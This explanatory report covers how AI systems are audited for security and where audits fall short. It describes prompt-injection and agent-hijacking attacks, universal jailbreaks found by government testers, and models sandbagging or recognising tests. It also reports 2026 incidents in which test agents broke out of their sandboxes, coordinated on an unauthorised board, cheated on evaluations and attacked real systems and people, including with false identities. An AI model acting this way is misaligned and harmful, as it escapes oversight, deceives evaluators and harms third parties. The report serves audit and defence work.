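A threat model is a description of who might attack a system, what they can reach and what they want. The email assistant has at least two kinds of attacker: an outsider who can send it an email but has no account, and an employee who wants to read colleagues' files. Because "Is the assistant secure?" is too vague to test, the auditor uses the threat model to write specific questions, such as whether an outsider's email can make the assistant send a contract to an outside address.

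The main danger at this stage is too narrow a scope. Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for a conclusion that is right about the part an auditor examined but wrong about the whole. For example, a developer might protect its main product well but give business partners a preview version with weaker filters. A model that refuses harmful requests in a chat window might still do harm once other software connects it to tools and lets it work through many steps. The auditor therefore needs the right to widen the scope during the audit, and should report what the audit left out and why.

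### What each kind of access can show

The access that a developer grants limits what the auditor can conclude.

| Access | What the auditor can do | What the auditor can conclude | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public interface | Send inputs and read outputs, as a customer would | Whether particular attacks work on the product, and roughly how often | Whether a harmless answer reflects a refusal or a lack of ability |
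| Interface with safeguards removed | Switch off filters, or question a version that never learned to refuse | Roughly what the model could do if its safeguards failed, and how much each safeguard adds | Abilities that prompting does not bring out |
| Weights | Inspect the model's internal calculations, compute attacks from them and retrain it | Whether brief retraining restores behaviour that safety training suppressed | How the developer stores the weights and decides on releases |
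| Internal documents | Read test results, incident records and security policies | Whether the developer's claims match its records | Whether the product resists attack |

Auditors with "black-box" access see only a model's inputs and outputs, while "white-box" access gives them its full workings and "grey-box" access is anything in between. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) found that the voluntary outside audits publicly known at the time had relied mainly on black-box access. They objected that a model accepts too many possible inputs to test them all, so auditors have to guess which ones matter. Black-box tests had also proved unreliable at finding jailbreaks and backdoors. An auditor with the weights can calculate how a small change to an input would alter the output, and use this to construct an attack.

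Mathbabe, a practising auditor, disagreed in *Black box auditing is fine* (2024), arguing that an audit should establish whether something is going wrong and leave the cause to the engineers who will fix it. Mathbabe works from historical records of how a system treated real people, so there is no need to guess at inputs. This is persuasive for an algorithm that hospitals already use, but a security audit before release has no such records, and attackers deliberately look for inputs that ordinary users would never send. Still, mathbabe is right that the auditor can leave the cause to the engineers. An auditor who shows that an attacker can extract a contract by sending an email has found a serious problem, even if nobody can say which weights are responsible.

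*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum for any audit because it provides concrete evidence about the specific system. Even an auditor with the weights and every internal document should still attack the finished product.

The labels are imprecise. Casper and colleagues do not count retraining among the techniques that ordinary grey-box access allows, but *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) counts retraining on the evaluator's own data as grey-box. Readers therefore can't tell from the phrase "grey-box audit" alone whether the auditor tried to remove the model's refusals by retraining it, so the report should list what the auditor was able to do.

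Charnock and colleagues also propose three standard packages of access. AL1 combines black-box access with minimal information about the model, and might suit a minor update. AL2 combines grey-box access with substantial information, for a model with a significant jump in capability. AL3 combines white-box access with comprehensive information, for a still larger jump or a release decision that depends on the evaluation. The packages are an attempt to specify what counts as "appropriate" access, which the EU's Code of Practice requires but does not define.

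A short schedule limits an audit as much as restricted access does. Under the Code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most model evaluations, but outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week, according to Charnock and colleagues. Evaluators with three weeks or less can find obvious problems using existing tools, but they usually have no time to design new tests or repeat those that went wrong.

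Developers have good reasons to be careful about deep access. An evaluator who sees the probabilities behind each word of output may be able to work out the model's size and design, and leaked notes on how to defeat a filter would help attackers. One solution is an interface that lets the auditor run any analysis on the weights but not copy them. Auditors also need to keep their tests secret from the developer, which could otherwise train the model to pass them. Brundage and colleagues describe a trial, with Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute, of secure hardware that protects both sides' secrets, but so far it has been tried only on small systems that are not in commercial use.

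### What a run of failed attacks proves

The test plan should specify what counts as a successful attack and how many attempts the auditor will make. If the auditor records these choices before seeing any results, neither side can quietly redefine success later. For the email assistant, the auditor might send 300 emails that each contain a hidden instruction, and count an attack as successful whenever a dummy contract leaves the company. Good plans also leave time for unscripted red teaming.

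Suppose all 300 attempts fail. If the attempts are independent and each has the same chance *p* of success, the probability that *n* attempts all fail is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this probability falls to 5%. That value is about 3/*n*, or 1% for 300 attempts. The true success rate may be zero, but 300 failures do not rule out a rate of up to 1%.

At a success rate of 1%, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. An attacker who made 300 attempts, as many as the auditor did, would have about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. The auditor would need about 3,000 failed attempts to lower the upper bound to 0.1%. The bound is also weaker for any single kind of attack. If the 300 emails covered ten kinds of attack, with 30 attempts each, the auditor could rule out only success rates above roughly 10% for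 each kind.

These figures assume that the auditor's attempts are independent, but they often are not. An auditor might take ten ideas and write 30 versions of each. If the versions of an idea tend to succeed or fail together, the test is closer to ten attempts than to 300, and the upper bound for new ideas of the same sort rises to about 26%.

Real attackers violate the assumption more severely because they learn from each failure. An attacker who notices that the assistant ignores commands but follows polite requests will make the next request polite. If the chance of success starts at 1% and rises by 0.1 percentage points after each failure, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is above 99%, compared with 63% for an attacker who learns nothing. Attackers also share what they find. Once someone publishes a reliable jailbreak, the next attacker's first attempt will probably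 succeed, whatever rate the auditor measured.

The 3/*n* rule is therefore most useful as a check on overconfidence, because it shows how little a short run of failed attacks proves even under favourable assumptions. To learn how well the system withstands a determined attacker, the auditor has to act like one, changing tactics after each failure and putting the most effort into whatever comes closest to working. The report should then state how much time and skill went into the attempt, because a single success rate no longer describes it.

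### From a successful attack to a release decision

To rate a finding, the auditor considers what the attack achieves, who could carry it out and how reliably it works. Suppose a hidden instruction in an email makes the email assistant forward a contract in two of 300 attempts, while a user can make it swear in 120 of 300. The leak is rarer but much more serious, because any outsider can keep sending emails and the company can't recover a contract once it is sent. Two competent auditors may still rate the same finding differently. Brundage and colleagues suggest measuring how often auditors who see the same evidence reach similar conclusions.

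The auditor's report covers the scope, the level of confidence, the conclusions, the reasoning and any recommended fixes. The developer should see a draft so that it can correct factual errors, and Brundage and colleagues want the final record to include the developer's objections and the auditor's answers. They also propose that the company's board receive the full text and that the public receive a summary. The auditor would confirm that the summary is fair, because a developer could otherwise publish only the reassuring findings.

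Legal risk may also affect the wording, because it gives developers a reason to press auditors for mild language. According to the law firm Cooley, the Illinois law that requires audits from 2028 also requires developers to publish a summary and a redacted report within 30 days of receiving the audit. Cooley warns that findings could become evidence in lawsuits and enforcement actions, and advises developers to review the role of legal privilege.

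Developers can often repair a flaw in more than one way. The developer of the email assistant could retrain the model to ignore instructions from outsiders, or require the user's approval before the assistant sends any attachment outside the company. The approval rule is easier to check because ordinary software enforces it regardless of what the model produces, but some users will approve requests without reading them.

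A retest can easily be too small to show that a repair worked. If the original attack succeeded in two of 300 attempts, there is about a 50% chance that 100 further attempts would all fail even if the repair had done nothing. The auditor would need about 450 failures in a row to be reasonably confident that the rate had fallen. The auditor should also try variations that the developer has not seen, since a filter may block only the wording in the report, and should check that the assistant still handles ordinary requests.

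The developer normally decides whether to release the system, unless a law gives a regulator that power. This decision goes wrong when nobody has agreed in advance which findings would delay a launch. People then argue about severity as the launch date approaches, and the developer loses money for every week it waits. A rule set at the start is harder to weaken. For example, the rule could be that in 3,000 attempts, no email from an outsider may cause the system to send a contract outside the company.

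### China's test by question bank

China's recommended standard GB/T 45654-2025, *Cybersecurity Technology* (Standardization Administration of China, 2025), sets out an unusually detailed test method, with question counts and pass marks. It lists 31 risks. Eight concern political and other prohibited content, such as inciting subversion or promoting terrorism, and nine concern discrimination. Five are commercial violations, and seven are violations of people's rights, such as defamation. The last two cover inaccurate or useless answers in sensitive services such as medical information.

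Appendix B of the standard describes the test. The tester first builds a bank of at least 2,000 questions, with at least 50 on each political or discrimination risk and at least 20 on each other risk. These minimums add up to 1,130 questions, so the tester decides how to distribute the remaining 870. From this bank the tester randomly selects at least 1,000 questions, puts them to the model and has people judge the answers. Software judges the answers to another sample of at least 1,000 questions. In both checks, at least 90% of the answers must be free of all 31 risks.

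The tester checks refusals with two smaller banks of at least 500 questions each. One bank contains questions that the model should refuse. The tester draws at least 300 of these, and the model must refuse at least 95% of those drawn. The other bank contains acceptable questions on subjects such as Chinese history, culture and the political system. The tester again draws at least 300, and the model may refuse no more than 5%. Without this second requirement, a developer could pass by making its model refuse almost everything.

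A sample of 1,000 questions measures the average to within about two percentage points, but an average can hide complete failure on particular risks. If three of the 31 risks each had 50 questions in a bank of 2,000, a model that gave unacceptable answers to all of those questions and answered everything else properly would fail about 75 of the 1,000 sampled questions and pass comfortably. With a separate pass mark for each risk, the model would fail.

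All the numerical pass marks concern content. A few of the listed risks, such as revealing trade secrets or personal information, overlap with security, but the test uses a fixed set of questions and does not require the tester to adapt after a refusal. The pass marks would also be far too lenient for attacks. If a prompt injection worked 5% of the time, an attacker would have about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in 60 independent attempts.

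The standard requires providers to regularly audit the code and development frameworks they use, inspect the model for backdoors, monitor inputs for injection attacks and keep the training environment separate from the live service. However, under Appendix B, the assessor checks the audits and backdoor inspections only by reading documents. The assessor confirms that the provider has a policy on code audits and a method for detecting backdoors, and that records show it used them. The appendix contains no instruction to search for backdoors independently or to attempt a prompt injection. A provider with the required documents could therefore pass even if its own inspection had missed a backdoor.

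*Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), from China's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, used the same question-bank sizes as the 2025 standard. It also told providers to pay attention to the risk that AI could write malware or help create biological weapons. The 2025 standard has no equivalent passage, so its test focuses even more heavily on content.

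### When the released version differs from the tested one

An audit's findings apply to the system the auditor tested, but developers often change their systems. A product can become less secure even if its weights stay the same. Brundage and colleagues call this configuration drift, and their examples include a new tool, a relaxed filter and a rule that sends some users to a different model. If the developer of the email assistant added calendar access after the audit, an outsider could hide instructions in a meeting invitation, a route the auditor never tested.

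Charnock and colleagues warn that a model may change so much during a 20-day evaluation that the results no longer describe the version the developer launches. A longer test is more thorough, but it increases this risk unless the developer freezes the model. Retraining the model to fix a flaw also means that earlier results may not describe the launched version.

As a partial remedy, the auditor can record the exact model version and settings, and check at launch that the released product matches them. If the developer controls the servers, the auditor can compare the statistical pattern of the public product's outputs with that of the tested model. The audit report should also list the changes that would invalidate its conclusions. There is no agreement on how large a change must be to require a new audit. The Chinese standard requires the provider to reassess its model after "important"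 updates but doesn't define the word, so providers have considerable room to treat an update as minor.

### When a model recognises a test

A model may behave differently when its input looks like a test, even if it has no intentions. Test inboxes often have recognisable features, such as invented company names or only six messages, and training could have linked these to cautious behaviour. An email assistant might then ignore a hidden instruction in the auditor's artificial inbox but follow the same instruction in a real one.

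More attempts would not correct this error, because 3,000 attempts in an unrealistic inbox would give the auditor a precise estimate only of how the assistant behaves in unrealistic inboxes. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* claims that black-box results are guaranteed to match a system's behaviour in practice, but this holds only if the auditor tests the released configuration and the model treats the test like ordinary use.

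The problem also affects tests of what a model can do. A model could "sandbag", or deliberately perform below its ability, for example to score too low to trigger a developer's safety rules. Charnock and colleagues note that when Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed low rates of deception, Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models, raised the possibility that the model had recognised the tests. A low rate could mean that the model seldom deceives, or only that it seldom does so when the setting resembles an evaluation.

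To reduce the risk of being misled by a model that recognizes a test, auditors can make test inboxes look like real ones and read the reasoning that some models write before they answer. If that reasoning mentions a test, the result deserves less weight. The absence of such a mention proves little, because the written reasoning may omit something that affected the answer. Auditors with access to the weights can also look for signs of recognition in the model's internal activity.

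A simpler cause of misleadingly good results is that the developer trained the model on the test questions. Brundage and colleagues want developers to promise not to keep or train on an auditor's material without permission. They also suggest that auditors add a distinctive marker to their test files. If a later model can reproduce the marker, the files were probably in its training data.

### Auditing the developer as well as the model

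Testing a model reveals little about how its developer protects the weights, so the auditor also examines the developer's controls, meaning the rules, technical barriers and records intended to prevent theft and careless releases. The methods resemble those of a financial audit. For example, the auditor might choose one past release, read the policy that applied to it, and check whether the required tests took place before the launch and who approved any exception. Interviews can show whether staff follow the policy when a deadline is close.

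Brundage and colleagues argue that auditors should treat the whole company as the main subject, since a company can defend its product well but its storage poorly. They report that at least two leading AI companies have had research-related intellectual property stolen.

According to Cooley, the auditor in the Illinois audit will judge whether a developer has substantially complied with the law, assess its internal controls and identify material deviations. An auditor can learn from these checks that a developer skipped a test it had promised to run, which prompting the model would never reveal, but not whether the tests it did run were any good. The most useful audit combines these checks with direct testing of the model, for instance by reviewing a developer's record of a prompt-injection test and then repeating part of the test.

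### Grades of assurance

Two audits can reach the same favourable conclusion from very different evidence. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate how much confidence a conclusion deserves. The AALs are easy to confuse with Charnock and colleagues' AL1 to AL3, which describe only the access an evaluator receives.

| Level | What the auditor does | What the auditor could miss | Estimated cost |
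|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Spends weeks to a few months testing one system, relying heavily on the company's statements | Abilities that are hard to bring out, differences between documents and practice, any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Spends months repeating some internal tests, reading decision records and interviewing staff | Problems outside the sample, secret training runs, sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
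| AAL-3, high | Monitors the company for years, with full access to its models and the right to examine anything | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself, tampered hardware | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Verifies claims continuously through hardware checks, surprise inspections and several independent teams | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

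The wording of an auditor's conclusion should depend on the level of the audit. After an AAL-1 audit of the email assistant, the auditor could report that they found no reliable way to extract a contract in three weeks of testing. After an AAL-2 audit, the auditor could add that the developer's own tests gave similar results when repeated, and that the developer followed its release procedure. Neither conclusion would justify calling the company "secure", because at both levels the auditor assumes that the developer is not actively hiding anything.

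Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. In January 2026 they considered AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible. They describe their cost estimates as highly uncertain, and several of them work for organisations that assess AI systems and would gain business if the proposal succeeded. Even so, the estimates suggest that cost is a weak excuse for skipping a basic audit. The top of the AAL-1 range, $600,000, is about 0.12% of $500 million, the annual revenue at which the American state laws start to treat a company as a large frontier developer.

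Higher levels are harder to justify for every product. A company choosing an email assistant mainly needs to know that the released version resists realistic attacks, which a careful AAL-2 audit could test. A government that suspects a developer of hiding a dangerous model needs evidence that does not depend on the developer's honesty. Until AAL-3 becomes practical, auditors can offer that government little more than a check of what the developer chose to show them.

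## What tests before release have found and whether the fixes held

The fullest public record of outside security testing dates from 2025, when two government bodies, CAISI in the United States and the AI Security Institute (AISI) in Britain, tested products from OpenAI and Anthropic under voluntary agreements. Both companies published their accounts on September 12, 2025, OpenAI in *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* and Anthropic in *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*. Neither account gives severity ratings, so readers have to judge each vulnerability by what an attacker could have done with it.

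| Tests | Access | Duration | Findings | Repair | Retest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI on ChatGPT Agent | Early access, then the released product | July 2025; exact length not given | Two vulnerabilities that formed part of an attack on a user's session and accounts | Within one business day | None reported |
| AISI on the biological-misuse safeguards of ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 | Prototype safeguards, models without some refusals, the safety monitor's written reasoning | May to August 2025 | More than a dozen reports, including universal jailbreaks | Several kinds of fix; times not given | Universal jailbreaks still possible, but only with sophisticated techniques |
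| CAISI and AISI on Constitutional Classifiers, Anthropic's filters against jailbreaks | Prototypes, models with and without protection, design documents, the filters' scores | About a year | Several universal jailbreaks and other ways past the filters; total not given | Patches and one redesign; times not given | Later tests produced another universal jailbreak |

### The ChatGPT Agent repair

ChatGPT Agent operates a computer for its user, including on websites where the user has logged in. CAISI found two conventional software vulnerabilities in it. The product's other protections seemed to make both useless to an attacker, but CAISI combined the vulnerabilities with agent hijacking, a form of prompt injection, in an attack that worked about half the time. The attack could have let a sophisticated attacker control the systems the agent was using in that session and impersonate the user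 on other websites.

OpenAI writes that CAISI's team at first thought the vulnerabilities could not be exploited, but CyberScoop attributes that view to OpenAI's engineers. An auditor who rated the two vulnerabilities only separately would have called them minor. CAISI's team was able to find the more serious risk because it included specialists in both conventional hacking and AI agents.

OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day. It doesn't say what it changed, but such a quick fix was probably to ordinary software, since retraining and rechecking a model usually takes longer. If so, the fix blocked this attack but left the model no better at ignoring hidden instructions, and hijacking could work again if combined with a future bug. A retest would have been easy, because if the fix had done nothing, an attack that works half the time would fail ten times in a row only about once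 in a thousand. OpenAI reports no retest, although it may have run one.

The case is also weaker evidence for testing before release than it first appears. CAISI used its early access to learn how the product was built, but by OpenAI's account it red-teamed the agent after launch. Before launch, according to VentureBeat, 16 researchers with PhDs relevant to biosafety submitted 110 attacks, 16 of which exceeded OpenAI's internal risk thresholds, and OpenAI's engineers deployed fixes. Those researchers were experts on biological misuse, so nobody should have expected them to find a way into a user's accounts.

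### Each round finds new flaws

AISI repeatedly attacked a prototype of OpenAI's safeguards, and OpenAI strengthened it between attacks. The two met about once a week. Some repairs closed gaps in the product's settings that could let harmful material through without triggering moderation. For others, OpenAI changed how it enforced its policies or trained its filters further. It also tested its monitoring against the universal jailbreaks AISI had found.

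By the end of testing, AISI judged the safeguards substantially stronger. Developing its remaining attacks set off so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have banned a real attacker before the attack was ready. AISI could continue because OpenAI had switched off account bans for the tests. The result is encouraging about a lone amateur, but less so about an attacker who spreads the work over many accounts or develops a jailbreak on a similar model before using it on OpenAI's.

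Testers found that certain false statements in a text could get it past Anthropic's filters, and the company patched the flaw. A more sophisticated universal jailbreak exposed a weakness in the design of the safeguards, so Anthropic restructured them instead of only blocking that attack. The testers also built software that automatically improves weak attacks, and used it to turn a mediocre jailbreak into an effective universal one. Anthropic was still working on its response when it published its account.

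As far as outsiders can tell, both companies fixed the flaws they heard about, and further testing found more. A developer can truthfully announce that it fixed everything its auditor reported while its model remains breakable, so the amount of work needed to find the next flaw is a more informative measure.

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares two leading systems released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to break the safeguards of the first and over seven hours to break those of the second, about 40 times as long. By the time the report was published, AISI had found a universal jailbreak for every system whose safeguards it had tested.

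The 40-fold increase comes from comparing two systems that AISI doesn't name, in tests of biological misuse, one of the areas that developers defend most heavily. For the first system, an expert took 10 minutes to find and apply a jailbreak that was already public. The second system required a new one, so part of the increase is the extra time it takes to develop a jailbreak rather than find one.

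AISI found much less progress in areas other than biological misuse, and in models whose weights anyone can download. A speaker in the talk *State of Jailbreaks* said that some companies' latest models take around 30 minutes to break, while others' take five hours. Using data from a public attack competition, AISI found that capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attack. The developer's effort on defences appeared to matter far more.

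The tests reported in 2026 fit this pattern. In the GPT-5.6 system card, which describes the model's tests and safeguards, OpenAI reports using over 700,000 GPU hours, or about 80 years on a single GPU, to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. Human experts and external testers also looked for gaps. AISI still found universal jailbreaks for cyber misuse in every round of testing up to the launch, according to a summary of the card by the security company Penligent.

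OpenAI reports that its next flagship, GPT-6 Astra, refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests that the company chose itself, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, the model it replaced. But a successful jailbreak could probably do more damage with Astra than with Sol. Irregular, a security company that tests models for OpenAI, reports in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that Astra solved 86 of 226 hacking challenges, while Sol solved 34.

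A one-time audit can show that a developer has repaired a list of known flaws, and roughly how much expert work it took to find another. But that estimate goes out of date as new attack techniques appear, even if the model never changes. In February 2026, AISI introduced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, which an audit finished in January could not have taken into account.

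Both OpenAI and Anthropic argue that continuing collaboration finds more than single evaluations. The record supports them on this point, although they have an obvious interest in preferring a flexible partnership to a formal audit with a published verdict. A law that relies on audits should therefore require a new round of tests when a significant new attack technique appears or the developer changes its model.

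### Tests that broke into real systems

When testers switch off a model's safeguards and give it hacking tools, the test environment is the main barrier between the model and other people's computers. In 2026 this barrier failed at two leading developers and two outside testers.

The best-known failure was the attack on Hugging Face on July 11–13. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated in August and found that about 700 agents had joined the attack, whereas the roundup by Lau and colleagues described a single OpenAI agent. The 700 were among about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents that had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. METR concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the evaluation's scoring software worked, rather than to steal the answers.

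Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the company, which was running the test, discovered that its agents were probably responsible on July 20, four days after the disclosure and a week after the attack ended.

OpenAI has since tightened its security. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI tightens defenses after AI agents breach research environment*, AI systems now sort almost all initial security alerts before people see them, and the company is setting up limited automatic responses to some detections. It also uses models to look for unintended connections and excessive permissions in its own systems. For Astra, OpenAI reports that it uses stricter isolation, monitors everything the model does, including its written reasoning, and can block internal use based on an evaluation for unintended behaviour.

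On July 30, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) traces them to misconfigured evaluations dating back to April, and reports that a malicious software package from Mythos 5 ran on 15 systems. Anthropic said it planned an independent review with METR. In an August 31 post, it added that it had halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. These measures reduced the risk of another accident but also interrupted testing meant to find flaws.

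A configuration mistake also caused the incident at Irregular, which OpenAI (2026) described in August. Irregular had asked OpenAI's models to find hidden information in a simulated network and told them that they had no internet access, but they did. The invented name of a target happened to match a real web address, and a model broke into the real site, apparently mistaking it for part of the exercise, and found and used login details for it. Irregular paused the evaluations, added safeguards and began an audit, and it has reported related incidents with other companies' models.

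AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs of a cyber exercise in which AISI deliberately gave seven models internet access. In ten runs, between July 25 and July 28, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and created several false identities to persuade a maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no evidence of resulting harm.

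Nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 and one of the 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol included such actions. These proportions are poor estimates of how often either model would misbehave elsewhere, because the runs were not independent. One agent left accounts and other material online, and later agents found and reused them.

AISI identified several causes. It had decided that open internet access was an acceptable risk with earlier, weaker models, and it did not revisit that decision quickly enough. Nobody had told the agents what they were allowed to do online. Some runs also had faulty instructions, which led the agent to believe it could not succeed within the rules. The faulty instructions explain only part of the behaviour, since agents also acted outside the rules in some runs where they had everything they needed to solve the task properly.

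AISI had already reported warning signs. In April, it said that an agent inside one of its closed test environments had worked out the institute's name despite countermeasures. A week before the incident came to light, the institute reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

AISI's general network monitoring detected unusual traffic up to three days after the activity began. Staff contained the incident within about an hour. They informed OpenAI on August 3, six days later. That is slow when a company's model may have attacked strangers and is running in other tests, though it would be fast for an ordinary flaw report.

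The institute is now restricting internet access in its cyber exercises, adding live monitoring that can block actions, and checking that each task has a legitimate solution. OpenAI said in August that it would recommend security controls to outside testers for riskier evaluations. These changes are sensible but voluntary. If a law requires tests of dangerous capabilities, it should also set containment rules for whoever runs them and a deadline for telling victims.

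AISI has since studied the same behaviour more safely by simulating every target. In September it tested whether models would attack out-of-scope targets through the software those targets rely on. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that Astra, with OpenAI's cyber filters off, completed such an attack unprompted in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Containment that was adequate for the older model may therefore be inadequate for the newer one.

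### What outsiders can't check

The public learned the findings of the 2025 tests almost entirely from the companies that the governments had tested. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) and AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* confirm that the work took place but refer readers to the companies' posts for the details. The companies chose which flaws to describe, and they gave only one repair time across all three cases.

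The public also cannot tell how many of CAISI's evaluations found a serious flaw or delayed a launch. SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026) argues that CAISI's credibility will depend on whether its assessments change what companies release. CAISI could publish how many hours it took to find the first serious flaw, how many days passed before the flaw was repaired and what the retest found. Publishing these results would give attackers little help.

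Even complete figures would not show how much the outside tests contributed. The safeguards that AISI tested for OpenAI also went through more than 5,000 hours of other testing, so nobody can say how much of the improvement was due to AISI. Comparing developers that invite outside testers with those that don't would not answer the question either, because the first group may spend more on security. A developer with several products could run a fairer comparison by choosing at random which ones outsiders test before launch, then having a separate team attack all of them and record how long each one takes to breach.

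## Who audits, who pays and whether required audits work

A company that hires its own auditor can replace it. If an auditor's report delays a profitable launch, the company may choose a more lenient auditor next year, and other developers may do the same. An auditor that needs the business therefore has an incentive to write a favourable report, even if nobody asks for one.

Credit ratings provide some evidence of this. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites a comparison of two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by those companies and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more when the company-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake.

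### Four ways to choose and pay an auditor

| Design | Who chooses the auditor | Who pays | Who oversees the auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company-paid auditor with independence rules (Illinois) | The developer | The developer | The state receives a redacted report |
| Public register (California's AB 1405) | The client, from the register | Normally the client | The state controls the register |
| Licensed verification bodies (FRONTIER Act) | The developer, from the licensed bodies | The bill does not say; probably the developer | The Commerce Department can revoke a licence or order another assessment |
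| Government testers (CAISI) | The government | Taxpayers | The agency's managers and Congress |

Illinois uses the simplest design. A large developer must retain an independent third party with technical expertise in frontier model safety, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The state can fine a developer that fails to do so up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

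The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), as introduced in July, includes a similar yearly audit and defines independence more precisely. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make the fee depend on the result. These rules ban the most blatant conflicts of interest, but the auditor still has a reason to please the developer, which decides whether to hire it again the next year.

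California passed two AI auditing bills in 2026, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. AB 1405 creates a register of auditors and bars anyone not on it from offering or conducting an AI audit. SB 813 asks a state agency to convene working groups on standards for verification bodies. The original plan went further and had the state designate those bodies itself. A register can keep out unqualified auditors, but registered auditors still have an incentive to please their clients.

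The FRONTIER Act would add a stricter check for developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. They would have to hire a licensed verification body to judge whether their safety measures were adequate, not only whether they had followed their own rules. To get a licence, the body would have to show that it was independent of the AI industry and submit its methods for approval. It would report at least every six months to the government and the developer at the same time, which would give the developer less chance to negotiate the wording.

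The developer would still choose among the licensed bodies, and the bill leaves the details of its conflict-of-interest rules to later regulations. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* describes a framework that would go further, with pooled funding for evaluators and safeguards to stop developers from shopping for lenient ones.

Government testers don't depend on fees from the developers they test. But CAISI works under voluntary agreements, so a developer that dislikes its findings can stop cooperating. This gives the agency a reason to stay on good terms with the companies it tests. Public funding also doesn't protect CAISI from the political pressure its critics fear.

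The threat of lawsuits could make private auditors more careful, but the FRONTIER Act would remove most of it. A licensed body would be immune from claims over a catastrophe involving a model it had assessed. The only exception is for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, which the victim would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. Some protection may be justified, because one lawsuit could bankrupt a small auditing firm and few people would enter the business with that risk. But this rule would also protect auditors who were merely careless.

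The main remaining penalty is losing the licence. Fathom, which promotes independent verification, praises the bill for letting the government revoke a licence when a verifier's work "does not hold up in the field". But the bill concerns disasters that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. These should be rare, so unless the government rechecked its work, a lenient verifier could keep its licence for years before a disaster exposed it.

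Reputation also restrains auditors. The Transparency Coalition gives the example of Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that collapsed after approving the energy company Enron's fraudulent accounts. The collapse probably frightened other auditors, but Arthur Andersen had a valuable reputation to protect and approved the accounts anyway.

### The Gujarat trial

The strongest evidence on auditors' incentives comes from a trial involving factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, the state has required certain highly polluting plants to submit a yearly audit. The plants in the trial chose and paid the private firms that audited them.

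As safeguards, the regulator recertified audit teams every two years and could remove those that filed false reports. No team could audit more than 15 plants a year, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. Yet plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while Duflo and colleagues estimate that a proper one cost roughly 40,000 at a typical textile plant. Many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements they reported.

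The researchers worked with the regulator to test a different system in 2009 and 2010. They randomly placed about half of 473 plants in the new system, which changed four things:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
- Independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning. The study calls these visits back-checks.
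- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also made surprise visits, or back-checks, to some plants in the old system to test how honest ordinary audits were. Auditors reported that 93% of these plants met the limit for particulate matter, a form of air pollution, but the back-checks found that 59% exceeded it. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, compared with 19% of the back-check readings. Across all pollutants, about 29% of audit readings falsely showed compliance.

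The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, to roughly 5% of readings. Audit firms that worked in both systems at the same time reported more honestly in the new one, so the improvement did not come merely from better auditors joining the new system.

Plants in the new system also polluted less, averaging 0.21 standard deviations below the others about six months after the last audits. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the estimated change in air pollution was small enough to be due to chance. The share of readings within the legal limits barely changed, because the dirtiest plants made most of the cuts. Those plants also faced the greatest risk of punishment. The regulator threatened closure or cut off a plant's power in over 70% of cases when a reading was more than ten times the limit, but in less than 10% of cases when it was under 1.5 times the limit.

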